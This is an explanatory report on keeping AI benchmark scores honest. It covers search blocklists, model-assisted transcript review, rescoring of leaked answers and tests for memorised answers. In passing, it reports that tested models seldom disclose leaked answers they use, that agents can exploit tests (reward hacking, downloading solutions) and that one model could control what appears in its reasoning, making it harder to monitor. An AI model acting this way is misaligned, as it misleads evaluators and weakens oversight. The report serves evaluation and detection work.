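The fetch tool needs its own check because a model can follow a link from an allowed page to a blocked one. It should check both the requested address and the final one, since a link may redirect to another site. It also helps to record each refusal, with the question and the pattern that matched, because otherwise the evaluator can't find out how often the list was needed or how often it blocked harmless pages.

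For the Fable 5.1 test, Anthropic also restricted the fetch tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as those in search results or linked from pages the model had opened. The company adopted this rule after finding in internal testing that a fetch tool without it could give a model wider web access than intended.

The restriction also helps against contamination. A model may have memorized a dataset's address during training, and an ordinary fetch tool would let it open that address without searching. Under the restriction, it can open the dataset only if the address appears in a search result or on another page. It can still open unlisted copies if an allowed page links to them, so the fetch tool still needs the blocklist. The restriction also prevents the model from going straight to a useful reference work whose address it has memorized.

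A blocklist covers only the tools it is applied to. The HLE tests also let the model run code, and NIST's review of Cybench showed that an agent with a command line can download a solution without any search tool. An evaluator therefore has to block network access for code or apply the same rules to it. In tests with several cooperating agents, every agent's tools need the blocklist. Anthropic ran BrowseComp with teams in which a lead agent could start any number of helpers, each with its own search and fetch tools. Even one helper without the blocklist could find an answer and send it to the lead in an ordinary message.

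### Blocking by what a page contains

The Claude Opus 5 card has a second blocklist, for BrowseComp, with 14 address patterns. They include the word `browsecomp`, four arXiv numbers and the location of OpenAI's test code. Anthropic also blocked any search result or fetched page whose text contains "browsecomp", regardless of case.

This rule catches reposts much better than a list of addresses does. A new blog post that prints a BrowseComp question and names the benchmark will trigger the rule on the first day, whatever site it is on. The false positives are mostly news stories and papers about AI, which a model rarely needs when identifying a footballer or an old newspaper article.

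The rule misses a page that gives a question and answer without naming the benchmark. It also depends on the benchmark having an unusual name. "HLE" would match too many ordinary words, but "Humanity's Last Exam" should work nearly as well as "BrowseComp". The three HLE lists have no content rule.

An evaluator could also compare each page with the test question, which the tool already has, and withhold any page that shares, for example, 13 consecutive words with it. This would catch copies that don't name the benchmark and copies at unknown addresses, but it would have the same weaknesses as n-gram filters for training data. For a benchmark like MedMCQA, whose answers appear on exam sites that never mention AI, it would probably work better than any list of addresses.

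The HLE and BrowseComp lists share only two patterns, `huggingface.co` and `hf.co`, so a list written for one benchmark offers little protection for another. In the June card, Anthropic describes web-enabled tests on DeepSearchQA and DRACO, two benchmarks for research agents, but doesn't mention a blocklist for either.

### Whole sites and the cost of overblocking

Whole-site patterns made up 13 of the list's 43 patterns in June and 40 of its 73 in September. Part of the increase came from widening blocks on single pages. In July the list blocked one page on the web archive `archive.is`, and by September it blocked the whole service under seven addresses. The block on the personal site `xiaowenz.com` also grew from one page to the entire site.

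Blocking a whole site makes sense when copies appear faster than anyone can list them, as on Hugging Face. But a whole-site pattern may not cover everything a company hosts. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* is at an address ending in `hf.space`, which Hugging Face uses for small web applications. No pattern on the three printed HLE lists matches that address. A leaderboard normally shows scores, not answers, so this gap may be harmless.

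Blocking a whole site also blocks the legitimate material on it. Hugging Face hosts software manuals, model descriptions and thousands of datasets unrelated to any benchmark. The documentation there may be the best source on the web for a question about how a language model processes text. Archives hold the only surviving copies of some old pages, and a translation service may be the easiest way to read a source in another language. These losses are concentrated in certain subjects, so the overall score can hide them. For example, blocking Hugging Face will lower a model's score more on machine-learning questions than on questions about Latin poetry.

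To measure how much a blocklist harms legitimate searches, an evaluator can take questions that show no sign of a leak and run them with and without the blocklist. Any fall in accuracy is mostly due to lost legitimate sources. Small effects are hard to detect this way. With 2,400 questions and a score of 60%, one run has a standard error of 1 point, so detecting a half-point loss would take several repeats. A simpler check is to read a random sample of the blocked pages and count how many contained test material.

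When a developer claims that a model is highly capable, overblocking is the safer mistake because it makes the score too low. But underblocking is safer if the developer is using a low score to argue that the model lacks a dangerous skill. A person misusing the model would have the whole web, so a test that blocked useful sources would understate what the model could do for them. For these tests, it is better to block individual pages, accept more leaks, and correct for them afterward.

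### When to update the list

Anthropic's HLE lists grew from 43 patterns in June to 54 in July and 73 in September, so a list that is a few months old probably has gaps. It makes sense to update the list just before a test. An evaluator can search for each benchmark question with the same tool the model will use and look for copies in the results. The list should also include pages that reviewers found in earlier transcripts.

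The list should stay fixed during the test. If someone adds a pattern halfway through, the model answers the later questions under different conditions. A similar problem arises when a developer compares a new model with an old one that was tested with a shorter list, because the new model may lose access to both leaks and useful sources that the old one could reach. Running both models on the same day with the same list avoids this. If that costs too much, the developer can rerun the old model on only the questions where it saw a newly listed page.

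### A fixed collection of documents

A blocklist allows every page that nobody thought to exclude, so the evaluator has to predict where copies of the questions will turn up. With a fixed collection of documents, such as the one in *BrowseComp-Plus*, the evaluator doesn't have to do this because the search tool can return only pages that someone chose to include.

A fixed collection of documents permits a much stronger check, because an evaluator can search all of it for the questions before the test, using n-grams, embeddings and a model as judge. A clean result then applies to everything the model could retrieve, within the limits of those methods. The collection also stays the same from one year to the next, so a later model can take the test under the same conditions. The guarantee fails if the model can reach the web some other way.

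However, a fixed collection makes the test less realistic. Benchmark designers choose the documents so that the questions are answerable, which makes useful documents far more common than they are online. A model could do well on this test and still be poor at judging whether a web page is trustworthy. Building such a collection would also be harder for HLE than for BrowseComp, because someone would have to decide which background reading is fair for 2,500 expert questions.

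Scores did not fall when Anthropic removed external network access from one of its biology tests, in which models extend laboratory protocols, between the July and September cards. Claude Opus 5 rose from 78.4% to 80.0% and Mythos 5 from 68.1% to 69.7%, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 60.5% in both cards. The two small gains may be due to chance. There is therefore no sign that network access had been raising scores on this test.

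Live-web and fixed-collection tests work best together. Anthropic included a grading prompt for *BrowseComp-Plus*, which uses a fixed collection, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, and its later cards report scores on the live-web version. If one model leads another only on the live web, possible reasons include leaks and better handling of messy pages. Reading the transcripts can help distinguish between them.

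### What developers state about blocking

Anthropic's printed lists differ in how much an outsider can reconstruct:

| System card | Benchmark | Patterns | Matching rule printed | Further restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | HLE | 43 | Yes | None described |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | HLE | 54 | Yes | None described |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | BrowseComp | 14 | Yes | Blocks pages that contain "browsecomp" |
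| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | HLE | 73 | No | Fetches only addresses already seen |

A blocklist applies only to tests the developer runs itself. In the June card, Anthropic took the HLE scores for Gemini and GPT models from published results. The chart therefore compares Claude models tested under Anthropic's list with other models tested under their own developers' rules.

The same caution applies to newer results. Anthropic reports HLE scores with tools of 74.2% for Fable 5.2, 67.7% for Opus 5.5, 65.6% for Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and refers readers to the Fable 5.2 system card for the methods. If leaks still affected only about 3% of HLE's questions, as they did for some agents in mid-2025, they could explain the 2.1-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 but not Fable 5.2's 17-point lead over GPT-6 Astra. To interpret the smaller gap, readers need to know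 whether both models had the same blocklist.

LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, a page that tracks published scores, lists the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 at 60.0% with tools and 42.7% without, and notes that DeepSeek's model card doesn't describe the tools. DeepSeek may well have blocked copies of HLE, but readers of the card can't tell how much of the 17.3-point gain came from pages that Anthropic's tools would have blocked.

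Independent leaderboards only partly solve this. Zoom set up its leaderboard because HLE's official one focuses on models without tools. Zoom warns that indexed copies of the benchmark may distort the scores of agents that search. It also points out that many comparisons mix scores on the full benchmark with scores on the text-only questions, where models usually do better. Collecting developers' scores in one table can't remove the differences between their blocklists. To remove them, one evaluator has to run all the models with the same search tool, blocklist and questions.

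## Reviewing transcripts and correcting the score

A blocklist can't cover copies nobody has found, so a model may still read leaked answers during a test. The evaluator can check the transcripts for this afterwards. Usually a second model reads every transcript and flags answers that seem to come from benchmark material. A person reviews the flags, and the evaluator rescores the confirmed cases.

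### How the review works

Anthropic followed this procedure for Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. Another of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read all the transcripts of Opus 4.6 taking HLE with tools and flagged those in which Opus 4.6 might have retrieved an answer from a page about HLE. Staff then read the flagged transcripts and marked the answers wrong in confirmed cases.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that reviewed the Cybench logs, has three models review each transcript, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Each model also receives the original score, the intended solution and a rubric that lists the kinds of cheating to look for, with examples of what does and doesn't count. Each model gives its confidence in a finding from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported the cases that averaged 5 or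 more.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the models used to review transcripts often flagged legitimate solutions to hacking challenges as cheating, and that they became significantly more reliable once they had the official write-ups. For a question-answering benchmark, the equivalent is to give the reviewing model the question and its reference answer, so that it can look for both in the retrieved pages.

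CAISI also recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewers, which might flag every internet search, and narrowing the rubric later. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for this. When an event is rare, people can check every flag by hand, so false positives do little harm. A missed leak does more harm because nobody reads that transcript again.

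Transcripts can be extremely long, as Opus 4.6 could use up to 10 million tokens on one BrowseComp question. Models tend to overlook details in the middle of long texts, so *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends splitting transcripts into parts. It also recommends making the reviewing model cite the passage it relies on, because reviewers sometimes report content that isn't there. The log also has to include the original pages, since Opus 4.6 summarised its earlier context whenever it reached 50,000 tokens, and a summary could omit the copied question that a reviewer needs to see.

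### What a reviewer can and cannot see

The clearest evidence of a leak is a retrieved page that contains the test question and its answer, followed by the model giving the same answer. A person can confirm such a match quickly. The transcript may also show whether the model had reached that answer before it opened the page.

A hint is much harder to detect when the model uses it without mentioning it. Suppose a question asks for an obscure enzyme, and the model opens a forum thread that discusses the benchmark in different wording and names the enzyme. If the model then investigates that enzyme first, its transcript looks much like one in which the model thought of the enzyme itself. A memorised answer is even harder to detect because there is no retrieved page to find.

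*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of apparent memorisation. In a hacking test, Opus 4.6 used a program's secret key without looking it up. Two reviewer models flagged this, but they and the human grader rated it only a potential violation because the key was public knowledge.

The researchers also altered some tasks so that the tested model received the solution. The transcripts rarely showed this clearly. The models often worked through the task in good faith, and sometimes failed it with their own wrong solution. Reviewers caught nearly all the runs in which the researchers had told the model to reveal that it had the answer, but models seldom disclose real leaks. A transcript with no sign of a leak can therefore mean that the model never saw the answer, saw it and ignored it, or used it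 without saying so.

The model's written reasoning is sometimes conclusive, but evaluators can't count on it. Anthropic ran its single-agent BrowseComp test with extended thinking switched off because Opus 4.6 scored higher that way. In September 2026, Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was among its models best able to control what appears in their extended thinking, and called this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The retrieved pages are more dependable evidence, and a program can compare them with the test questions even if the model never mentions them.

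### The corrections to Opus 4.6's scores

After the release, Anthropic ran an improved review and found cases that the original one had missed. It listed the corrections in the system card's changelog in February and March 2026:

| Test | Newly flagged solutions | Treatment | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE with tools | 3 | Marked wrong | 53.1% | 53.0% |
| BrowseComp, single agent | 3 | Marked wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
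| BrowseComp, team of agents | 11 | Rerun with the leaks blocked; 8 stayed correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |

On BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, the team's original score corresponds to 1,099 correct answers. The rerun reduced this to 1,096. Anthropic could have treated the same 11 solutions in two other ways:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark all 11 wrong | 1,088 / 1,266 | 85.94% |
| Rerun the 11 questions | 1,096 / 1,266 | 86.57% |
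| Drop the 11 questions | 1,088 / 1,255 | 86.69% |

The highest and lowest results are 0.75 points apart, about three times the size of Anthropic's correction. They differ because each rule implies a different number of the 11 questions that the team would have answered correctly without the leaks. Marking the solutions wrong implies that it would have answered none correctly. Dropping the questions implies that it would have done as well on them as on the rest, which works out to between 9 and 10 correct answers, compared with 8 in the rerun.

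### Choosing a rescoring rule

Rerunning is usually the best choice because it measures accuracy on the leaked questions without the leak, which the inflation formula requires. Here c is 11/1,266, or 0.87%. Accuracy on the 11 leaked questions fell from 100% to 73%, so the inflation was about 0.24 points. The result of a single rerun of 11 questions depends partly on luck, but one more or one fewer correct answer changes the score by only 0.08 points. The evaluator also has to review the new transcripts, since the model may find another copy.

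Marking the solutions wrong requires no reruns, so the developer has no chance to repeat a question until the result looks good. It also keeps a model from raising its score by breaking a rule against looking up answers. CAISI suggests automatic failure where such rule-breaking is common. But this would have marked the team of agents wrong on eight questions that it could answer with the leaks blocked. As with overblocking, a score that is too low is a serious problem if the developer is using it to argue that the model lacks a dangerous skill.

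Dropping the leaked questions is useful when nobody can rerun the model, as when an outside reviewer has only the logs. It also doesn't penalise a model whose search tool happened to return a copy. CAISI mentions discarding affected samples as an option when violations are rare. However, if the leaked questions are harder than the rest, dropping them makes the score too high. Different models would also lose different questions, so a fair comparison requires dropping the same ones for every model.

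The choice matters far more when leaks are common. In Wang and colleagues' test on MedMCQA, the agent scored 87.3% and retrieved published answers to about 24% of the questions. Counting its correct answers to those questions as wrong would give a score of about 64%, while dropping the questions would give about 85%. If the agent would have answered 72.5% of those questions correctly without the leaks, a rerun with the leaks blocked would give about 82%.

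Comparing two scores is fair only if both follow the same rule. On the corrected BrowseComp scores, the team leads the single agent by 2.84 points. If Anthropic had marked all the newly flagged solutions wrong in both tests, the lead would be 2.21 points. Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup, so its chart of scores at different token limits mixes rechecked and older results.

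An evaluator can avoid much of this trouble by publishing both the rerun score and the score with every confirmed case counted as wrong. The second score is a lower limit that doesn't depend on chance variation in the rerun, but it doesn't account for leaks the review missed.

### How accurate model reviewers are

Across the three tests, the first review missed at least 17 cases. The changelog doesn't say how many it caught, so nobody can calculate its recall from the published figures. The improved review may have missed some cases too.

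Mohl and colleagues tested two reviewer models on several kinds of flaw, including "ground truth access", which means that the tested model had information that let it pass without doing the intended task. The reviewers read 1,081 transcripts from five agent benchmarks, and people checked 333 of them. The last two columns of the table apply the measured rates to a hypothetical test the size of BrowseComp, with 11 leaks among 1,266 transcripts:

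| Reviewer | Recall | Clean transcripts flagged | Leaks caught, out of 11 | False flags to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 16% | 8 | 201 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 5% | 5 | 63 |
| Flag if either model does | 75% | 20% | 8 | 251 |
| Flag on the rounded-down average of their ratings | 39% | 4% | 4 | 50 |

Requiring both reviewer models to flag a transcript saves people a lot of reading but misses most of the leaks. For a published score, it makes more sense for people to read every transcript that either model flags, even though about 250 are false alarms.

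These rates may not apply to BrowseComp. None of the five benchmarks was mainly a web search test, and the reviewers flagged almost every transcript from one of them, a hacking benchmark in which the model is supposed to look for hidden information. Copied questions are easier to recognise, and Wang and colleagues' detector, which looked only for these, had a recall of 83% in a small check. But Mohl and colleagues warn that their human graders may have missed violations. The graders could see the reviewer models' output, so they may have been less likely to notice a leak that both models had missed.

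The results in *BenchShield* (2026) are much worse. A model read 40 transcripts to identify reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. By majority vote over three attempts, it missed 65% of the real cases and flagged 62.5% of the clean runs, which is worse than chance. The sample is small, and the model had no records of what happened outside the transcript. Evidence of a web leak is usually on a page in the transcript, so it should be easier to find.

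Some critics object that using a model to review transcripts only replaces one evaluation problem with another, because somebody then has to evaluate the reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is far easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. That is plausible, but the measured miss rates are too high for an evaluator to trust a reviewer without testing it. Dubois and colleagues recommend comparing the reviewer's verdicts with labels from people who haven't seen those verdicts, and repeating the comparison whenever the reviewer model changes.

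An evaluator who knows the reviewer's recall can use it to adjust the score. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper about model judges of customer transactions, argues that evaluators should use a judge's miss rate to correct the reported result, not just report it alongside. If a review with 75% recall confirms 11 leaks, there were probably about 15 in total, so the reviewer missed about four. If those four resembled the 11, the model would have gotten about one of those four answers wrong without the leak, which lowers the score by another 0.08 points. This correction depends on an accurate recall estimate and assumes that missed leaks helped the model about as much as the ones the reviewer caught.

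### Putting a limit on the leaks that remain

People can also check for missed leaks by reading some of the transcripts that the reviewer didn't flag. If they read 300 unflagged BrowseComp transcripts chosen at random and find no leaks, the true leak rate among unflagged transcripts could still be about 1%.

If a share p of the unflagged transcripts contain a leak, the chance that n random transcripts contain none is about (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Any higher rate would produce a clean sample less than one time in 20. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for p gives a shortcut called the rule of three:

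upper limit on the leak rate ≈ 3 / n (with 95% confidence)

One percent of BrowseComp is about 13 questions. If the model would have got all 13 wrong without the leaks, the leaks raised its score by one percentage point, about four times Anthropic's correction. The rule sets the limit slightly too high here because 300 transcripts are nearly a quarter of the total. An exact calculation lowers the limit to 10 questions.

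The limit assumes that the sample is random and that the checker recognises every leak. Someone who reads only the shortest transcripts learns little about the long searches, where leaks may be more common. If the checker catches only a share r of the leaks, the limit rises to 3 / (r × n). With 80% recall, 300 clean transcripts allow a leak rate of up to 1.25%, or about 16 questions, and with 50% recall they allow up to 2%, or about 25. Mohl and colleagues make the same adjustment to the sample size. To rule out a violation rate above 5%, a perfect checker has to read 59 transcripts, and one who misses half the violations has to read 119. Neither checker can detect a hint that left no trace in the transcript.

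If the checker finds one leak among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%, or 20 questions. Finding one is also a reason to improve the reviewer's rubric and repeat the review on all the transcripts.

A sample of 300 transcripts would probably have exposed the problem in the team test, because it would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 11 missed leaks among the 1,266 transcripts. In the single-agent test, which had three missed leaks, a sample of that size would have had a 44% chance of including none. By the rule of three, showing that no more than three questions leaked would take about 1,266 clean transcripts, which is the whole test.

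Evaluators can use their reading time better by sampling only correct answers, because a leak can't have raised the score on a question the model got wrong. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking early whether flagged cases fall on successful or failed tasks. The team had 1,088 correct answers besides the 11 flagged ones. If the 300 transcripts come from this group and contain no leaks, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 11 questions on which a leak could have raised the score.

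## Testing a finished model for memorised answers

Reviewing transcripts rarely reveals memorised answers, and outside evaluators usually can't search the training data. They can still look for signs of memorisation in the finished model, mostly by comparing its results on questions it may have seen with those on questions it can't have seen.

### Splitting the benchmark into flagged and unflagged questions

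The simplest comparison is the difference between the model's score on questions that may have leaked and its score on the rest. A developer can flag possible leaks by searching the text of its training data, as ConTAM does. An outsider has to use other signs, such as an answer that was on a public web page before the developer collected its data.

Flagged questions may be easier than the rest, so the evaluator can compare the new model's score gap with that of an older model that can't have seen any of them. Suppose the new model scores 85% on the flagged questions and 70% on the rest, while a model from before the benchmark's release scores 60% and 50%. The older model's 10-point gap must come from difficulty, which leaves 5 of the new model's 15 points unexplained. If the flagged questions are a tenth of the benchmark, the leak inflated the new model's overall score by about half a point.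 This assumes the difference in difficulty changes both models' scores by the same number of points, which becomes less plausible the further apart they are in ability.

A leak may have raised the model's score even if there is no unexplained gap in accuracy between flagged and unflagged questions. The flags may have missed the leaked questions, or the leak may have helped with unflagged questions too, as semantic duplicates did for Olmo 3. The flagged group is also often small. With 50 flagged questions and 80% accuracy, the standard error is nearly 6 percentage points, so a moderate benefit would be hard to detect.

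### Claude Mythos Preview on SWE-bench

In April 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of this kind in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The model had scored far above its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on three versions of SWE-bench:

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 points |
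| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 points |

All three benchmarks take their problems from public code, so the solutions could have been in the training data despite Anthropic's filters. The company looked for memorised solutions in four steps:

1. A Claude model compared every patch (the code change a model submits) with the reference solution and rated the probability of memorisation from 0 to 1.
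2. A simpler program looked for long comments copied word for word from the reference solution.
3. Anthropic flagged a problem if either check flagged any attempt by any of the models it compared, and removed it for all of them.
4. It rescored the models on the remaining problems, and repeated this for every threshold of the rating.

Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at all thresholds. At 0.7, which Anthropic chose to be strict, the filter removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark. The lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, so even the smallest lead was still at least 6 points.

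A rating is needed because a correct patch can resemble the reference solution without being memorised. If a loop stops one item too early, nearly every competent programmer will make the same one-character correction. In longer patches, the surrounding code suggests what to call a new function and where to put it, and the problem description may include a proposed fix. Anthropic therefore told the rating model to discount any overlap that a competent solver would produce. Stronger signs of memorisation are a distinctive comment that matches the original, or identical code where several other solutions would have worked.

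A model that recalls a memorised patch may not have needed it to pass. In one case, Mythos Preview worked out, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the reference patch at the end, including its exact helper functions. It would probably have passed without recalling the patch.

A working patch is more likely than a failed one to resemble the reference solution, so a filter that flags problems based on the model's answers tends to remove problems that the models solved. This could make it look as if memory had helped with the flagged problems when it hadn't. Flags from training data don't have this weakness. The rating model would also miss cases where a model remembers the idea behind a fix but writes it in different code. Anthropic calls its detectors imperfect and doesn't report in the analysis what share of memorised answers they catch.

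The results also contain some evidence of memorisation. When Anthropic loosened the filter and added flagged problems back, the older models' pass rates fell, which suggests that these problems were harder than average. Mythos Preview's pass rate stayed about the same. Anthropic acknowledges that one would expect this if Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder problems, though a model that was much better at programming could produce the same pattern.

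A lead that survives filtering doesn't entirely rule out memorisation. The GitHub user kmdupr33 published code in *anthropic-error* that simulates two models on 500 problems. The older model solves 80% of them. The newer one solves those and half of the rest, and each extra solution gets a raised memorisation rating. On average, the newer model leads by 10 points on all the problems, by about 4.5 points at a threshold of 0.7, and by a little under 2 points at 0.4. So it stays ahead even though all its extra solutions have raised ratings. But the simulated lead shrinks by more than half at 0.7, a much larger proportion than the real leads lost.

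Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement over Opus 4.6, citing similar gains on internal benchmarks that are in no training data. That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker support for the 93.9% score itself, because memorisation could have added several points without accounting for most of the improvement.

### Rewording questions and changing their answers

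An evaluator who can't tell which questions leaked can alter a sample of the benchmark's questions and see whether the model's score falls. The evaluator writes a variant of each sampled question, checks that the variants are about as hard as the originals, and runs the model several times on both sets.

If a variant rewords a question but keeps the answer, a model that memorised the answer may still recognise the question, as Llama 2 probably did after training on rephrased problems. Changing the numbers or what the question asks for is a better test, because the memorised answer is then wrong.

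Anthropic tested for memorised answers on CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. It had searched the training text for questions with distinctive answers and found most of the question-answer pairs there. It then altered the question or the image in 100 items by hand. If the original asked for the second-highest line on a chart, for example, the variant could ask for the second-lowest. Mythos Preview, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the variants than on the originals.

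If Mythos Preview had depended heavily on memorised answers, its score should have fallen on the variants. But all three models improved, so the variants were probably somewhat easier. If they were 5 points easier, memorised answers could have raised a model's score on the original questions by up to 5 points without causing a drop on the variants. The sample of 100 questions is also small, with a standard error of about 3.5 points if accuracy is 86%, Mythos Preview's score on the full benchmark without tools. Anthropic's conclusion that contamination is unlikely to contribute meaningfully is plausible if it means there was no large effect, but the test couldn't have detected an effect of 2 or 3 points.

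A variant that changes only the question can't show whether a model remembers the chart's contents from its source paper, because that knowledge would help with both versions. Heavy practice on the same kind of question would also help with both.

A fall in score from the original questions to the variants is easier to interpret if you also give both sets to a model that can't have seen the originals. If that model's score falls by the same amount, the variants are just harder.

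Some benchmarks don't allow this check. Anthropic found many images from MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with pictures, in its training data, mostly from textbooks and homework sites. Only the few questions about charts and figures were easy to vary, and they weren't representative of the whole test. Anthropic left MMMU-Pro out of the system card because it could not estimate the effect of the leak.

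### Search questions without a search tool

BrowseComp's questions are supposed to require searching, so an evaluator can also check for memorised answers by switching off all the tools and counting how many questions the model still gets right. This is called a closed-book test.

Mythos Preview answered 24.0% of BrowseComp correctly with no tools and no extended thinking. Some of its answers were long and worked through the possibilities from general knowledge rather than recalling a memorised answer. Among answers of up to 5,000 tokens, 15.1% were correct, and Anthropic considers this a better upper bound on how much of the benchmark the model had memorised. It is not a strict limit, since a model may recall some answers only when it can think at length or sees a related web page.

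Memorisation probably raised the published score by much less than 15 points. With search, Mythos Preview scored 86.9%. If it had memorised 15.1% of the answers and got all of those questions right, it answered about 84.6% of the others correctly. It would presumably have answered about the same share of the memorised questions correctly by searching, so memorisation would have added about 2.3 points. That is still most of its 3.2-point lead over Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.6 may have memorised answers as well.

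*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a paper about whether search agents really search, reports closed-book results for several other models, ranging from 20.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 44.5% for MiniMax M2.5. A question counted as solved if any of four attempts was correct, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

Subtracting a model's closed-book score from its score with search doesn't isolate its searching ability, because closed-book knowledge doesn't simply add to what the model finds. In another experiment, the researchers removed everything that supported the right answer from a fixed collection of documents, then let models search it. MiniMax M2.5 solved only 8.0%, far fewer than it had without any search tool. Searching had apparently led it away from answers it could otherwise have given.

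### Questions newer than the training data

A model can't have memorised an answer that didn't exist when its developer collected the training data. An evaluator can therefore find the date of the model's newest data, including data from the later stages of training, and test the model on questions about later events or from later exams. If the model scores much lower on these questions than on an old benchmark of equal difficulty, the old score was probably inflated.

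The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place on 21 and 22 March, after Mythos Preview's training cutoff. The model scored 97.6% on the olympiad's six proof problems without tools, averaged over ten attempts at each, while Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. Three models graded each proof, and the lowest of the three grades counted. Two of the graders were Anthropic models, one of them Mythos Preview, but the third was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which found no faults in 58 of the 60 solutions.

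This is strong evidence that Mythos Preview didn't get its result by memorising the solutions. It may still have benefited from similar problems in earlier contests, which human contestants also study. Making ten attempts at each problem reduces the effect of luck, but six problems still aren't a broad sample of mathematics.

The protection is also temporary, because contestants and teachers discuss olympiad problems online within days, and any model with a later cutoff may have trained on the solutions. For a model released in June or September 2026, the evaluator needs to know the model's training cutoff as well as the contest date, or to check its training data.

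*LiveBrowseComp* introduces a larger set of fresh questions, also called LiveBrowseComp. People wrote its 335 questions in the style of BrowseComp, and each depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts come from sources such as film, sport and earthquake databases and lists of software security flaws. The researchers left out famous events, which models might learn about through later updates, and discarded any question that could be answered from older web pages alone.

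All 11 models they tested scored below 2% without tools, so memory was almost no help. With search, every model did worse than on BrowseComp. The table gives six of the 11, with scores averaged over four attempts:

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
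| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

The paper summarises the drops as roughly 25 to 40 points. Nine of the models fit that summary, but the full range is 13.8 to 35.8 points.

LiveBrowseComp appears to be about as hard for people as BrowseComp. Testers who had not helped to write the questions solved 30% of the BrowseComp ones and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp ones, and took about as long on each. They could use only web search and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up.

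This makes a large difference in difficulty less likely, but a test can be equally hard for people and harder for models. Recent and obscure facts appear on fewer pages, and an agent's search service may not have indexed them yet. An agent may also have more trouble than a person with a sports database or an interactive map. A fairer control would be questions by the same writers, from the same sources, about facts from several years ago. If models did much better on those, difficulty could not explain the gap.

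The differences between models are more informative than the average drop. If LiveBrowseComp were only harder, one would expect models with similar BrowseComp scores to lose similar amounts. But DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.5 were a point apart on BrowseComp and 10 points apart on LiveBrowseComp. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of all 11 models but scored higher than five of them on LiveBrowseComp. This suggests that some models' BrowseComp scores depend more on what they already know than others' do.

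Not everything the models already know is contamination, however. A model may have learned about a football club from an encyclopedia and used that to narrow its search, without having seen the BrowseComp question. *LiveBrowseComp* also makes this distinction. The drop therefore combines memorised answers, legitimate knowledge and perhaps some extra difficulty, so it would be wrong to subtract all of it from a BrowseComp score as inflation.

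LiveBrowseComp is now on Hugging Face, so later models may train on it or find it while searching. Keeping a test set private delays this, but *Benchmark Contamination* concludes that a private test set addresses only one of at least five types of contamination.

### Measuring how familiar the text is

Other tests measure token probabilities instead of checking the model's answers. A language model assigns each token in a text a probability based on the tokens before it, and training raises these probabilities for texts in the training data. An unusually high probability for a benchmark question may therefore be a sign that the model was trained on it.

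The earliest tests of this kind used the average probability of a text's tokens, but a simple sentence gets a high average even if it is new to the model. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) describes several corrections that researchers tried. One method, Min-K%, uses only the least probable tokens, because a text from the training data should contain few tokens with very low probability. Another adjusts for the text's simplicity, measured by how far a standard compression program can shrink it. A third compares the benchmark's questions in their published order with the same questions shuffled, since a model that trained on the file may assign a higher probability to the original order.

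Zawalski and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, proposed CoDeC, the method that NVIDIA later used to probe its Nemotron models. It rests on the idea that seeing one question from an unfamiliar benchmark helps a model predict the next, because the two share a format and style. A model that trained on the benchmark already knows the style, and the extra question may disrupt what it has memorised. The test has four steps:

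1. Measure the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of a benchmark question.
2. Put another, randomly chosen question from the same benchmark in front of it, and measure the original question again.
3. Subtract the first result from the second. A negative difference means that the extra question made the model less confident.
4. Repeat this for all the questions. The CoDeC score is the percentage with a negative difference.

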